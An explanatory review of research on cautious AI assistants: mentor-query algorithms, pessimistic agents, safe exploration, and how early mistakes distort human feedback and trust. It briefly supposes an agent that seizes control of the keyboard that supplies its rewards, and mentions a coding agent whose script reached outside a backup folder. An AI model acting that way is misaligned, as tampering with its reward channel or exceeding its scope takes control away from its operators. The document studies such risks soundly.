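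L × distance between the two situations

The constant L measures how quickly advice stops applying as situations change. If L is 0.1 and two folders are 0.02 apart, reusing one folder's advice for the other adds at most 0.002 to the risk.

The distance has to reflect what matters. In a later paper, the researchers give the example of spots on an X-ray. A spot of 3 mm and one of 3.1 mm usually carry similar risks of cancer. But if the risk jumps at 3 mm, a good description has to place the two spots far apart.

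### Why occasional questions can fail

Local generalization alone isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if an agent asks its mentor for help at a rate that falls to zero over time, then in the worst case the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor never would.

Suppose each situation is a number between 0 and 1, and divide that range into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is always safe. The other is safe at the edges of the section, but its risk of causing a catastrophe rises to 1 in 20,000 in the middle. The safe action varies at random between sections, so advice about one section doesn't help in the next.

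If the agent has a million steps and can ask 1,000 questions, at least 9,000 sections never get a question. The agent can only guess in those sections, so it makes about 450,000 wrong choices there. Each wrong choice carries an average risk of one in 40,000, so the agent's chance of getting through them all is about 0.00001.

The agent in this example fails because the mentor's behaviour is too complicated to learn from so few questions, although real people's rules are usually simpler. No single choice is very dangerous, and the agent would do no better if it knew the value of L and every situation in advance.

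### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that the mentor follows a rule from a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. For example, the class might contain every rule of the form "delete drafts older than a certain age". Even before learning the age, the assistant can infer that the mentor wouldn't delete a newer draft and keep an older one.

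One standard measure of a class's simplicity is its VC dimension, the largest number of cases that its rules could decide in every possible combination. The age rules have a VC dimension of 1. A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations don't cluster too tightly. Without that condition, an adversary who chooses the situations could keep presenting drafts whose ages fall just where the assistant is still unsure, and force one mistake after another. The class then needs a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter condition that the age rules don't meet.

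The algorithm works like this, for a choice between two actions:

1. Replace the class of rules with a finite list that approximates it, and give every rule the same weight.
2. At each step, ask the mentor with a small fixed probability. After an answer, lower the weight of every rule that disagreed with it.
3. If there was no such question, pick a rule at random, with heavier rules more likely, and see which action it recommends. After a question, use a rule that agreed best with the answer.
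4. Find the most similar recorded situation in which the mentor took that same action. If it is too different from the present one, ask the mentor, do what they show and record it. Otherwise, take the recommended action.

The random questions keep wrong choices rare, and the similarity check limits how dangerous each one can be. Suppose the chosen rule recommends deleting the drafts. The assistant looks for the most similar folder in which the mentor chose deletion. If that is a folder of holiday photos, the assistant asks the mentor. A nearly identical folder in which the mentor archived the drafts doesn't count, because it provides no evidence about deletion.

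With these assumptions, both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks go to zero as the number of steps grows. The result covers every set of risks that satisfies local generalization, since the agent never uses the risks to make its choices. But each assumption excludes something that happens in offices:

| Assumption | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| A mentor is always available and almost always safe | Unattended work, and people who approve without reading |
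| The mentor follows one fixed rule | People who change their minds for reasons the assistant can't see |
| The rule belongs to a class the agent knows | A wish that no rule in the class expresses |
| Advice carries over to similar situations | Small differences that change everything, such as a signature on a contract |
| The agent can tell how similar two situations are | A folder that looks familiar but isn't |

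Plaut and colleagues prove that the task can be impossible without local generalization, even for a simple class of rules and well-spread situations. They also stress that the guarantee depends on the quality of the mentor. If the mentor would eventually cause a catastrophe, an agent with no regret could too.

### Getting work done as well

An assistant can easily avoid catastrophe by doing nothing. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn reward, in a world where some actions permanently change what is possible.

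The "Heaven or Hell" problem illustrates the difficulty of learning when some mistakes can't be repaired. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent with no other information can't tell them apart, and it can't go back after trying one. A mentor solves the problem by showing the agent which action to take.

Some earlier work evaluates an agent only on how well it does from wherever it has ended up. By that standard, an agent in Hell does perfectly, since no action there is better than any other. An assistant that had lost every file could likewise make no further mistakes. Plaut and colleagues instead start the mentor and the agent from the same place, let each act separately and compare their total rewards.

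The proof has three stages. The first takes an algorithm that learns the right answer after every step and shows that it still works if it learns the answer only on randomly chosen steps. The second adds the similarity check, which gives an agent that avoids catastrophe. The third shows that any algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe under every admissible set of risks must also earn nearly as much reward as the mentor, so the agent needs no extra rule for earning reward. Such an algorithm can't drift far from the situations the mentor would have reached, because any drift could have been the catastrophe.

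The main drawback is how many questions it asks. If n numbers describe each situation, the share of steps with a question shrinks roughly in proportion to:

T^(−1/(2n + 2))

where T is the number of steps. Over a million steps, and leaving out the constants, that is about 3% when n is 1, 32% when n is 5 and 53% when n is 10. Describing a folder properly could easily take more than ten numbers. The researchers say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest starting it with a set of past examples so that it doesn't have to learn everything by asking.

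They also point out that the agent needs to measure distances perfectly, which is like having a perfect detector for unfamiliar situations. Nobody has such a detector. An assistant with a faulty one would go ahead in cases where it should ask.

### When there is no mentor

Liaw and Plaut study what an agent can do when nobody is available to help. At each step, it either follows an existing policy or abstains. Abstaining is always worth 0, while following the policy is worth at most 1 but could be arbitrarily bad. The policy is known to do well in familiar situations, and its value changes at a limited rate as situations become less familiar.

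An agent that always abstains is safe but never improves, because it never sees what would have happened if it had acted. This differs from delayed specification, where the assistant eventually learns the goal if it waits.

Two results show why an agent needs to judge when to experiment. If very unfamiliar situations are common enough, an agent that always acts on its first step can have infinite expected regret. But if every situation is very unfamiliar, no agent can guarantee that its average regret will fall, because it can't find out where acting is worthwhile without risking a disaster.

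Their algorithm draws a boundary around the familiar situations and always abstains outside it. Inside, it divides the situations into small groups, tries the policy in each, and stops using it in any group where the results show that it does harm. The boundary is wider for longer jobs. With a million steps, and a value that falls by at most 1 for each unit of distance, the agent will risk losses of up to about 14 to learn.

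That tolerance is a weakness for a file assistant. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that in their model a long enough job can absorb any loss, so no loss is catastrophic in every case. Someone who has lost a contract may still consider that loss catastrophic, however well the assistant handles the next million requests.

### The pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020) pursue the same goal differently in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. Their agent holds many possible models of the world, each with a probability, and plans for the worst of the more credible ones, rather than measuring how similar two situations are.

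A setting called β, between 0 and 1, determines how pessimistic it is. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It collects its most probable models of the world until their combined probability exceeds β.
2. It finds the plan with the best worst case across those models. That worst case is its cautious estimate.
3. It draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to its beliefs, and works out how well the mentor would do.
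4. If the mentor would beat the cautious estimate by more than a random margin, or if the cautious estimate is zero, it lets the mentor choose the action. Otherwise, it follows its own plan.

Suppose the outcomes for the folder are scored from 0 to 1, with 1 for the right action, 0 for a wrong deletion, and 0.83 for doing nothing or archiving needlessly. If β is 0.75, the agent's 0.8 belief in "delete" is enough for the set to contain only that possibility, so the agent ignores the other one and deletes the drafts. If β is 0.95, the agent has to consider both. The worst case is 0 for deleting now and 0.83 for archiving, so it plans to archive.

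A mentor who knew what the person wanted would get 1. The agent therefore defers if the random margin is below 0.17. If the margin is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, this happens about 8% of the time.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that its chance of deferring to the mentor falls to zero. The agent can also do better, for example when the mentor chooses between two actions by flipping a coin and the agent learns to favour the one that gives more reward.

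Their safety result is that, with β close enough to 1, if an event has never happened before, the agent will probably not cause it until the mentor has. Nobody has to tell the agent which events are bad or describe them, but the result only covers events that a program can recognise within set limits on time and memory.

For each event, the proof gives the agent a model that matches the real world until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Suppose the event is "someone empties the shared folder". As long as nobody has done so, this model fits the evidence exactly as well as the true one, so the agent can't rule it out. If β is high enough, the agent has to include the model when it works out the worst case, and the worst case for emptying the folder is then zero reward.

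The chance that this protection fails is at most:

(1 − β) / (c × w)

Here w is the agent's initial belief in the true model of the world, and c is the weight of the suspicious model relative to the true one. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, keeping the risk below 1% requires a β of 0.9999999, which makes the agent so pessimistic that it has to take very many unlikely models seriously.

That is the main drawback of the guarantee. In a forum post of the same name, michaelcohen (2020), who co-wrote the paper, says it isn't clear how useful the agent would be at a β high enough to trust. A more pessimistic agent has to observe more before it acts. Rohin Shah replied that, as with penalties for side effects, it may be impossible to find one setting that prevents every disaster and still leaves the agent useful.

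The calculations are also workable only with very simple sets of models. The original results don't give the number of steps the agent needs before it performs well, so someone deploying an assistant for a year can't tell whether a year is long enough.

### A simpler version with a time limit

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that only ever receives rewards between 0 and 1 but believes that a reward of −L is possible, where L is a large number chosen by the designer. Once the agent is used to high rewards, it sees little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. A mentor takes over when the agent's predicted value falls to −1 or below.

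Suppose L is 999, and the agent sees some chance of getting −999 forever and otherwise expects the maximum of 1. Its predicted value falls to −1 when that chance is 0.2%, so the mentor steps in at that point. With a larger L, the agent hands over at a lower risk.

The agent also lets a mentor take control at random moments so that it can learn from what the mentor does. The chance that a mentor takes over at a given step falls from 10% at step 1,000 to 1% at step 1,000,000. But each turn lasts many steps, and later turns are longer. If the agent discounts rewards by 10% per step, a turn at step 1,000,000 lasts about 23 steps, so the mentor is still in control almost a fifth of the time. In exchange, the agent's regret against its best mentor grows more slowly than the number of steps, and Ebtekar and Cohen give the rate.

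Its limits are similar to those of the earlier agent. It can't tell whether something new is harmless or dangerous, so it may never use a better method than its mentors know. The ideal version isn't computable, and nobody has tested an approximation. The guarantee also fails if a mentor causes the bad event. With a file assistant, for example, one careless deletion by the person could remove the protection against later deletions of the same kind.

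### Exploring from a known safe start

Some assistants don't need a mentor for each action because they start from a setting that is known to be safe. An exoskeleton, a wearable robot that moves a person's legs, can begin with a short, slow step and adjust it gradually. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) proposed SafeOpt, an algorithm for this kind of problem, in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*.

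Suppose the exoskeleton is looking for the most comfortable step length. Comfort runs from 0 to 10 and must never fall below 4. A length of 15 cm is known to be safe, and comfort changes by at most 1 for each centimetre. SafeOpt repeats four steps:

1. For every step length, it uses the results so far to calculate a range that very probably contains the true comfort. Say the range at 15 cm is 6 to 8.
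2. It works out which lengths must be safe. At 15 cm, comfort is at least 2 above the limit, so every length from 13 to 17 cm is safe too.
3. Among the safe lengths, it keeps those that might be the best, and those where a good result would prove that further lengths are safe.
4. It tries whichever of these has the widest range, and updates its estimates.

If a trial at 17 cm shows that comfort there is at least 7, the safe region extends to 20 cm. If the trial shows only that comfort is at least 5, the region extends to 18 cm. The safe region therefore grows faster where trials go well than it does near a danger.

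With high probability, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe setting and eventually finds nearly the best one it can reach safely, which might not be the best one overall. If steps of 22 to 24 cm are unsafe and 27 cm would be ideal, the algorithm never reaches 27 cm. The guarantee also depends on the assumed limit on how fast comfort changes. If comfort can drop by 3 within a centimetre, the calculation at 15 cm no longer shows that even 16 cm is safe.

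*ROIAL* (2021) describes a test of a related idea in which three non-disabled people walked in a lower-body exoskeleton while the researchers varied four features of the gait. The system learned from comparisons between gaits and from simple ratings, since people can give these more reliably than an exact score. It concentrated on gaits it expected the person to find acceptable and avoided the rest. The participants agreed about some features and differed on others, so a gait that suits one person may not be a good starting point for the next.

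Three people are enough to show that the method can work, but too few to show how often it would make someone uncomfortable. The system also estimates the acceptable region from the person's own answers, so a wrong guess is most likely at the start, when it has the fewest answers.

Other methods protect the agent's total reward instead of each step. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) does this for bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options whose average rewards it doesn't know. The agent has a familiar default option, and its total reward must always stay above a set share of what the default would have earned. It tries another option only if even a bad result would keep its total above that share.

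In the folder example, suppose archiving is the default and scores an average of 2 per request. The assistant's total score must stay at or above 90% of what it would have scored by always archiving, and the worst result of a deletion is −50. It can't risk its first deletion until it has archived the drafts in 259 folders, because only then is its total far enough above the 90% limit to absorb the worst result. If the worst result is −5,000, it must first archive the drafts in about 25,000 folders.

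This protects the person from a bad run of experiments, but it still allows the assistant to lose the drafts once its surplus over the requirement is large enough to cover the loss. Liaw and Plaut note that methods of this kind generally assume a limit on the harm one step can do, and a default that beats the requirement by a known amount. Without that limit, no surplus is large enough to cover the harm a step might do.

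### Learning to be cautious

All these methods need someone to supply a mentor, a safe action or a safety limit. *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2025) examines whether an agent can work out for itself what caution means in a new task.

One method trains many neural networks to predict rewards from the same experience, each starting from different random weights. The networks agree about familiar situations and tend to disagree about new ones. The agent then repeatedly draws N of these networks and adjusts its behaviour to increase the reward predicted by the k networks that predict the least. This makes the agent very cautious when k is 1 and N is 20, while setting both to 10 makes it use the average of all ten predictions.

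In the first task, the agent sees a handwritten digit and chooses among eleven actions. Ten of them name a digit and earn a reward of 1 if correct. The eleventh, which is like a request for help, always earns 0.25, but nobody tells the agent that it is special. After training, the researchers showed the agent pictures of clothing and letters, so no digit was correct.

| How often the most cautious agent chose the eleventh action | Clothing | Letters |
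|---|---|---|
| One policy for all the pictures | 29% | 6% |
| A separate policy for each picture | 89% | 68% |

An ordinary agent chose it less than 2% of the time on clothing. The cautious agent still labelled about 97% or more of familiar digits correctly, so caution didn't make it much worse at its normal work. When it treated a letter as a digit, the letter usually looked like one, such as an "o" or an "s".

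Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021), in an earlier version of *Learning to Be Cautious*, explain why this works. All the networks learn that the eleventh action earns the same amount whatever the picture, so their predictions for that action still match when the picture is strange. Their predictions for the other actions differ, so an agent that plans for the worst prefers the eleventh.

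The later tasks made the cautious choice harder to spot. In one, agents could not ask for help, and wrong answers were penalized more for choosing higher digits than lower ones. The cautious agents shifted towards lower digits when they saw unfamiliar pictures. In another, asking for help was useful only when a signal showed that help was available. The cautious agents asked much more often than the others when the signal showed help was available, and never asked otherwise.

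The last task was a simple driving simulation. During training, obstacles appeared only at the side of the road. When the researchers put them on the road, ordinary agents kept driving at nearly full speed. The cautious agents slowed down and had fewer collisions, at lower speeds.

When the researchers trained the networks on only 1% of the digits, with some noise in the rewards, the agents showed no extra caution, however pessimistic the setting, because they hadn't yet learned that the eleventh action was reliable. With 10% of the digits, they became more cautious. An assistant therefore can't rely on learning caution from its new user, since it would lack caution when it knows least. It would have to learn caution before deployment or start with fixed limits.

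The method also assumes that the agent knows what its actions do and is unsure only about how much people value the results, so it would not have helped the coding agent whose script followed links out of a backup folder. The current version needs exact calculations that are practical only in small worlds.

### Safe choices that the person doesn't want

These guarantees cover only the harm that each model defines. SafeOpt keeps a measured quantity above a limit, but someone has to choose the quantity and the limit. If the designer of an exoskeleton measures only stability, the device can satisfy the guarantee while keeping a person upright in a gait that hurts their knee.

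When a mentor defines safety, the result depends on whose wishes the mentor follows. Suppose the mentor is a company's IT manager who always deletes drafts after 30 days, but a lawyer at the company needs hers for years. An assistant that learns perfectly from the manager will delete the lawyer's drafts, and its regret, measured against what the manager would do, will be zero. Asking the manager more often wouldn't help, because the answer would be the same each time. The mentor needs to be someone who knows what the user wants, or at least would check.

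The pessimistic agent avoids being the first to cause an event, which is little help with a mistake that has already become routine. If it has always filed the lawyer's notes under the wrong client, this caution won't stop it from doing so again. Pessimism can still protect against some misunderstandings of the agent's goal. michaelcohen imagines an agent that considers two explanations for its rewards: they depend on how satisfied its operators are, or on which keys someone presses on a particular computer. An agent certain of the second explanation might seize control of the keyboard. A pessimistic agent that still takes the first one seriously won't, because it expects that doing so would make the operators unhappy. This protection depends on the agent including operator satisfaction among the explanations it considers.

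Learned caution has a similar gap, because it works only when the networks disagree. Suppose every user in the training data wanted old drafts deleted. All the networks would learn that deletion reliably earns a reward, and they would probably predict the same for a new user, whose folder looks like all the others. Planning for the worst of their predictions would then make no difference, and the assistant would delete the drafts even if the new user wanted to keep them.

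## How early mistakes change the feedback that follows

Caution makes early mistakes rarer but doesn't rule them out. After a mistake, the assistant depends on the person to correct it through what they say or do. But the mistake can change those corrections. The person may judge the next action by comparison with the bad one, or lose trust and stop using or correcting the assistant. They may also tire of giving feedback. And if they are still working out what they like, the assistant's choices affect what they find out.

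### People grade against recent behaviour

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. After each step, participants moved a slider between −50 and 50, labeled from a mild electric shock to treats.

The researchers told each participant that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and programmed its first two runs to match. On the third run, every dog took the same route, a detour that avoided the green squares but wasn't the shortest. These are the scores for the first step of that run:

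| The dog's first two runs | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Bad: straight through the green squares | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright: the detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good: the shortest permitted route | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to praise the step if the dog had been bad and criticise it otherwise. The difference between the bad dog and each of the others was statistically significant.

MacGlashan and colleagues model this kind of feedback with the advantage function:

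A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then behaves as usual. V(s) is what it can expect if it behaves as usual from the start. The advantage is how much better the action is than the agent's normal behaviour. The results don't fit this formula exactly. When a dog repeats its usual detour, the advantage is zero, but people gave that dog −18.3, perhaps because it had failed to improve. The experiment shows that recent behaviour affects feedback, but not that people calculate a precise difference.

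The folder example shows how much this can matter. Suppose someone wants their drafts archived, and the assistant tidies a similar folder every day. As before, archiving is worth 10, leaving the drafts alone 0 and deleting them −50. If the person's feedback equals the advantage, it looks like this:

| What the assistant usually does | Value of its usual behaviour | Feedback for leaving the drafts alone | Feedback for archiving them |
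|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes | −50 | +50 | +60 |
| Deletes half the time, archives half the time | −20 | +20 | +30 |
| Leaves them alone | 0 | 0 | +10 |
| Archives | 10 | −10 | 0 |

Leaving the drafts alone is worth 0 in every row, but the person praises it after a bad start and criticises it after a good one. An assistant that treats this feedback as the action's value overestimates that value by 50 in the first row and underestimates it by 10 in the last.

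The error can also reverse the ranking. Suppose the assistant begins by deleting drafts, then leaves some alone and records +50. After two weeks of leaving them alone, it tries archiving and records +10. It concludes that leaving drafts alone is five times as good as archiving them, and goes back to leaving them alone. If it had recorded what the person was comparing each action with, it would know that leaving drafts alone beat deleting them by 50 and that archiving beat leaving them alone by 10, so archiving is the best of the three.

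### How COACH uses relative feedback

MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm called COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, that expects feedback of this kind. It adjusts the assistant's policy after each piece of feedback:

change in the policy = learning rate × feedback × (gradient of the action's probability / the action's probability)

The gradient is the direction of adjustment that makes the action more likely, so positive feedback raises the action's probability, negative feedback lowers it, and silence leaves it unchanged. Dividing by that probability stops actions from gaining extra weight just because they are common. If the feedback equals the advantage, the policy provably converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. In practice, the trainer can't see the policy and has to judge it from what the agent does.

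In the folder example, a COACH assistant that has been deleting drafts gets +50 for leaving some alone, so it does this more often. When it tries archiving, it gets positive feedback again and archives more. Once it usually archives, it gets negative feedback for leaving drafts alone and does so less often. The person can then stop giving feedback, and the assistant will keep archiving.

With COACH, a small wheeled robot learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes each. TAMER, an earlier algorithm that treats feedback as a fixed grade for an action, learned only the three simplest and kept forgetting what it had learned. In one test, the trainer gave the robot many quick rewards for staying still near a ball, and later a single reward for staying still when a cylinder was also present. The single reward lowered TAMER's estimate of the value of staying still,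 and the robot drove off.

The trainer was one of the researchers, so the test doesn't show how well COACH would work with someone who has never trained a robot. The algorithm also learns only from actions the agent has already taken, so feedback would come too late to prevent a permanent deletion. Because it changes behaviour directly, it doesn't produce an estimate of the person's preferences that the assistant could use to decide whether a question is worth asking.

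### Losing trust early or late

A mistake on the first day could do more damage than the same mistake a month later, because the person has seen little else, but the evidence for this is not clear-cut. In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (Desai, Medvedev and colleagues, 2012), people operated a robot that could steer itself or share control with them. The robot became less reliable at different points in different runs. These drops affected how much people trusted the robot and when they switched modes, but their trust depended more on their own actions than on the robot's performance.

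Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes* (2012), looking at switches that followed a warning about a wrong turn. They concluded that people took longer to recognise a drop in reliability when it came near the start. There were only 39 such switches, 11 of them in runs with an early drop.

In a later experiment, *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* (Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues, 2013) measured trust during the run as well as afterwards. Early failures lowered trust at the time, but the loss didn't show up in questionnaires at the end. Trust was also slow to change. *The role of successful human-robot interaction on trust* (2021) cites this research for a stronger claim, that the earlier failures come, the more they harm trust. The abstract of the 2013 paper doesn't make that claim. Its finding matters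 mainly to anyone who surveys users only at the end of a trial, since they may miss an early loss of trust.

People may also remember late failures better than early ones. Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues describe a well-known bias in which people remember the last item in a series best, then the first, and then those in the middle. A failure on the first day might therefore matter less after a month of good work. But someone who stops using the assistant that day never sees the good work, so the failure is also their most recent memory of it.

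*The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette and Wagner, 2015) studied robots that guided people through a navigation task. After a robot failed once, people's trust dropped significantly in the second round.

### When trust recovers

People may also become more tolerant as they get used to a robot. In *Do Mistakes Matter?* (Wald, Puthuveetil and Erickson, 2024), ten younger adults tried one robot that wiped shaving cream off their leg and another that fed them with a spoon. Nine older adults tried only the feeding robot. Each robot completed three trials without an error, then made three planned errors over the next six, such as leaving cream on the leg or flinging food at the person. Participants filled in a trust questionnaire after every three trials.

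Younger adults' trust in the bathing robot fell when the errors began, then returned almost to its starting level even though the errors continued. Their trust in the feeding robot fell and stayed down. Wald and colleagues don't know why the two differed, but suggest that people may have seen the bathing errors as less severe. Older adults' trust in the feeding robot didn't change significantly, perhaps partly because only four of the nine reported noticing any errors.

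The study had only ten participants, so finding no significant difference between the start and the end is weak evidence of full recovery. The study also provides little evidence about mistakes on first contact, because every participant had already seen three successes.

Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, looked at whether an apology helps. Thirty people worked with a four-legged robot that fetched foam bricks and, in a separate task, counted them. In each task, the robot succeeded, then failed, then showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. The average trust scores out of 100 were:

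| | Fetching bricks | Counting bricks |
|---|---|---|
| After a success | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After a failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After the apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| Share of the lost trust recovered | 44% | 38% |

The score before either task was 65.3, so trust returned to its starting level after the first apology. But every failure came with an apology, so the study can't show how much trust would have recovered without one.

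### What people say and what they do

Stated trust is a poor guide to whether people will keep using an assistant. In the study of apologies, average trust was only about 4 points lower after the second apology than after the first, but the share of participants willing to give the robot another task fell from 90% after one failure to 63% after two.

The bathing and feeding robots show a similar mismatch between trust and willingness to buy. Trust in the bathing robot recovered, but only three of nine younger adults said they might buy it for an older relative. Trust in the feeding robot did not recover among younger adults, but 16 of the 19 participants would consider buying it. People may judge a robot largely by whether they want help with its task.

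People may leave a robot in control even when they trust it less. In Kaniarasu and colleagues' data, people who had accumulated more warnings trusted the robot less but let it steer itself for more of the time. The researchers suggest that these people couldn't tell the robot's failures from their own, so they chose the easier way to drive. An assistant that took heavy use as a sign of satisfaction would misjudge them.

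If people do become more selective about what they hand over, the feedback that remains can be misleading. Suppose someone has 100 folders, and wants the drafts deleted in 80 and archived in the 20 important ones. After one bad deletion, they tidy the important folders themselves. The assistant then sees only folders where deletion is right, so the probability it assigns to deletion being right rises from 0.8 towards 1. If the person later hands over an important folder, the assistant will delete the drafts with more confidence than it had before its mistake. To avoid this, it should treat a task that the person has taken back as evidence about what they want, and be slow to apply what it has learned from other tasks to that kind of task.

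### When people stop giving feedback

People often give less feedback as training goes on, and MacGlashan and colleagues cite several studies that found this. In one, an agent learned from people in an online chat room, and the decline in feedback made its learning harder.

People may stop giving feedback because they are tired of it or because the assistant has improved. In the folder example, the person no longer praises the assistant for archiving once it always does it. Their reaction to a new mistake can help distinguish the two explanations. If the assistant suddenly deletes some drafts, a satisfied person should object strongly, while a tired one may say nothing. A builder can check this by taking mistakes that were discovered later and counting how many the person objected to at the time.

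The difference affects how much an assistant can learn from silence. Suppose it starts with a belief of 0.8 in "delete", deletes drafts from three folders, and hears nothing. The person never objects to a deletion they want. If they object to an unwanted one with probability c, each silence multiplies the odds in favour of "delete" by 1/(1 − c):

| Chance that the person objects to an unwanted deletion | Belief in "delete" after three silences | Average loss from deleting again |
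|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9998 | 0.015 |
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 1.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.92 | 4.7 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 12 |

In a hypothetical example, a person objects to 90% of unwanted deletions on the first day but only 30% by the end of a long week. An assistant that still assumes 90% will see almost no risk in another deletion, even though the average loss is 4.7, so it will skip a question it should have asked. A drop like this is plausible because people caught few dangerous commands late in a session of permission prompts.

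The kind of feedback people are asked for seems to affect how long they keep giving it. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2022), in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, asked 20 people with no background in machine learning to help a simulated agent. Half graded the agent's actions, and half suggested what it should do. Those who made suggestions gave more accurate advice, gave more of it in each episode and were willing to help for longer.

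A suggestion can also contain more information than a grade. Choosing one of eight actions gives up to three bits, while "right" or "wrong" gives at most one. If the assistant deletes some drafts and the person responds "wrong", it still doesn't know whether to archive the next ones or leave them alone. If the person says "archive them", it knows what to do. That suggestion also means much the same whatever the assistant did earlier, so it avoids most of the problem with relative grading. However, Bignold and colleagues point out that the person has to know the right action in advance.

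An assistant could also limit how often it asks for feedback. *Quantifying the Effect of Feedback Frequency in Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Harnack, Pivin-Bachler and Navarro-Guerrero, 2022) trained simulated robot arms with a programmed teacher that pointed out mistakes at different rates. No single rate was best throughout training, and the paper recommends changing the rate as the robot improves. However, a programmed teacher doesn't get bored as a person might, and the robot could undo every mistake.

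### When people are still learning what they like

People can also give misleading feedback because they haven't yet found out what they want. Chan and colleagues study this with an assistive version of the bandit problem, the repeated choice among options with unknown rewards. Each round has three steps:

1. The person asks for one of the options, based on what they have experienced so far.
2. The assistant sees the request and carries out that option or a different one.
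3. The person sees what the assistant did and how much they like the result. The assistant never sees the reward.

If a person already knows what they want and only occasionally requests the wrong option, an assistant can keep its expected total regret finite, however long it works, by always carrying out the option they have requested most often. But the same rule can fail permanently with someone who is still learning what they want.

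For example, suppose someone can have their files sorted by date, which is worth 5 to them each time, or by project, which is worth 9. They have only tried sorting by date. They ask for it nine times out of ten, and ask for the other option on every tenth request to see what it is like. Over 100 requests:

- With no assistant, they discover on the tenth request that they prefer sorting by project. They then ask for that nine times out of ten, and their total is 828.
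- An assistant that follows the most frequent request treats every tenth request as a slip and sorts by date again. The person never sees their files sorted by project, and their total is 500.
- An assistant that shows them each option once, then follows the preference that emerges, raises their total to 896.

The second assistant is worse than no help because it blocks the requests that would have taught the person something. It also receives no sign that anything is wrong, since 90% of the requests match what it is doing.

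An early mistake can affect the feedback a person gives later. Suppose the assistant first archives the person's drafts somewhere the person can't find them. The person decides that archiving doesn't suit them and asks the assistant to leave drafts alone from then on. Their requests are now consistent, but the person has never seen archiving done properly.

Chan and colleagues prove that the assistant can still help a person who is learning what they want, if that person asks most often for whatever has worked best so far. The assistant tries every option at scheduled times, less and less often, and otherwise carries out the most frequent request. Its average regret per round then falls towards zero.

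They also ran simulations with four options and 50 rounds, each of which paid 1 or 0. The table shows how much an assistant changed the person's total reward, compared with no help:

| How the simulated person learned | Assistant that modelled their learning | Assistant that assumed they already knew |
|---|---|---|
| Usually repeated the best option so far, sometimes chose at random | +2.13 | −3.95 |
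| Stayed after a success, switched after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Chose each option in proportion to the chance that it was best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Followed a rule that researchers use to model people | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Learned almost optimally | −0.71 | −1.50 |

An assistant that ignored the person's learning did harm in four of the five cases. The exception was the rule meant to resemble real people, which weakens the results as evidence about actual users. No people took part. An assistant with the wrong model of how someone learns could also do harm. The assumption in the first row was the safest, because even when it was wrong it helped all four kinds of learner with room to improve.

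Chan and colleagues also estimated people's preferences from their first five choices. For three of the five kinds of learner, an estimate that assumed the person already knew what they wanted was worse than the prior, so the assistant would have done better to ignore those choices.

The person who switched after every failure learned poorly alone but was especially easy to help, because the assistant could tell from each request whether the previous result had been good. With its help, their regret was 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted learner. This suggests an assistant should make it easy for people to react to each result, even if their reactions look inconsistent.

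### Admitting errors

The strongest evidence for admitting mistakes comes from *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), which compared robots that showed full, partial or no awareness of their repeated failures. When the robot failed to grasp an object, people trusted it significantly more if it showed any awareness, and partial awareness worked about as well as full. When the robot made a planning error, people rated it higher if it showed full awareness than if it showed none, but the benefit of partial awareness wasn't statistically significant.

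*Human-Robot Interaction and Perceived Irrationality* (Shill, Hakim and Dey, 2024) offers weaker support. In the study, 94 people asked a small humanoid robot general-knowledge questions, and it deliberately got some wrong. After it apologised, 84% reported more trust in it. But the robot apologised for every error, so there was no comparison group without apologies, and trust fell when errors were frequent.

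An apology restores a robot's perceived warmth more than its perceived competence. In Naderi and colleagues' brick-fetching task, ratings of the robot's warmth recovered to the high 70s, but ratings of its competence reached only the low 60s. Among the five participants with the most negative attitudes to robots, the first apology lowered trust further. Several said they wanted an explanation, and that immediate action mattered more than an apology. A file assistant should therefore describe what it did and what it has repaired. A message such as "I deleted 36 drafts that you wanted to archive, and have restored 34 from the bin" also shows the person what they still need to correct, which they might otherwise miss.

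### Recording the comparison and asking again

An assistant can store each piece of feedback with a note of what it did in the days before. It can then interpret "much better" as a comparison with that earlier behavior. The dog experiment supports this reasoning, but none of these studies tested such a record with a working assistant. The record also can't show what the person remembers. Someone who saw one bad deletion may believe that the assistant deletes drafts all the time. When praise follows a mistake, the assistant could ask, "Is this how you want it from now on, or just better than last time?"

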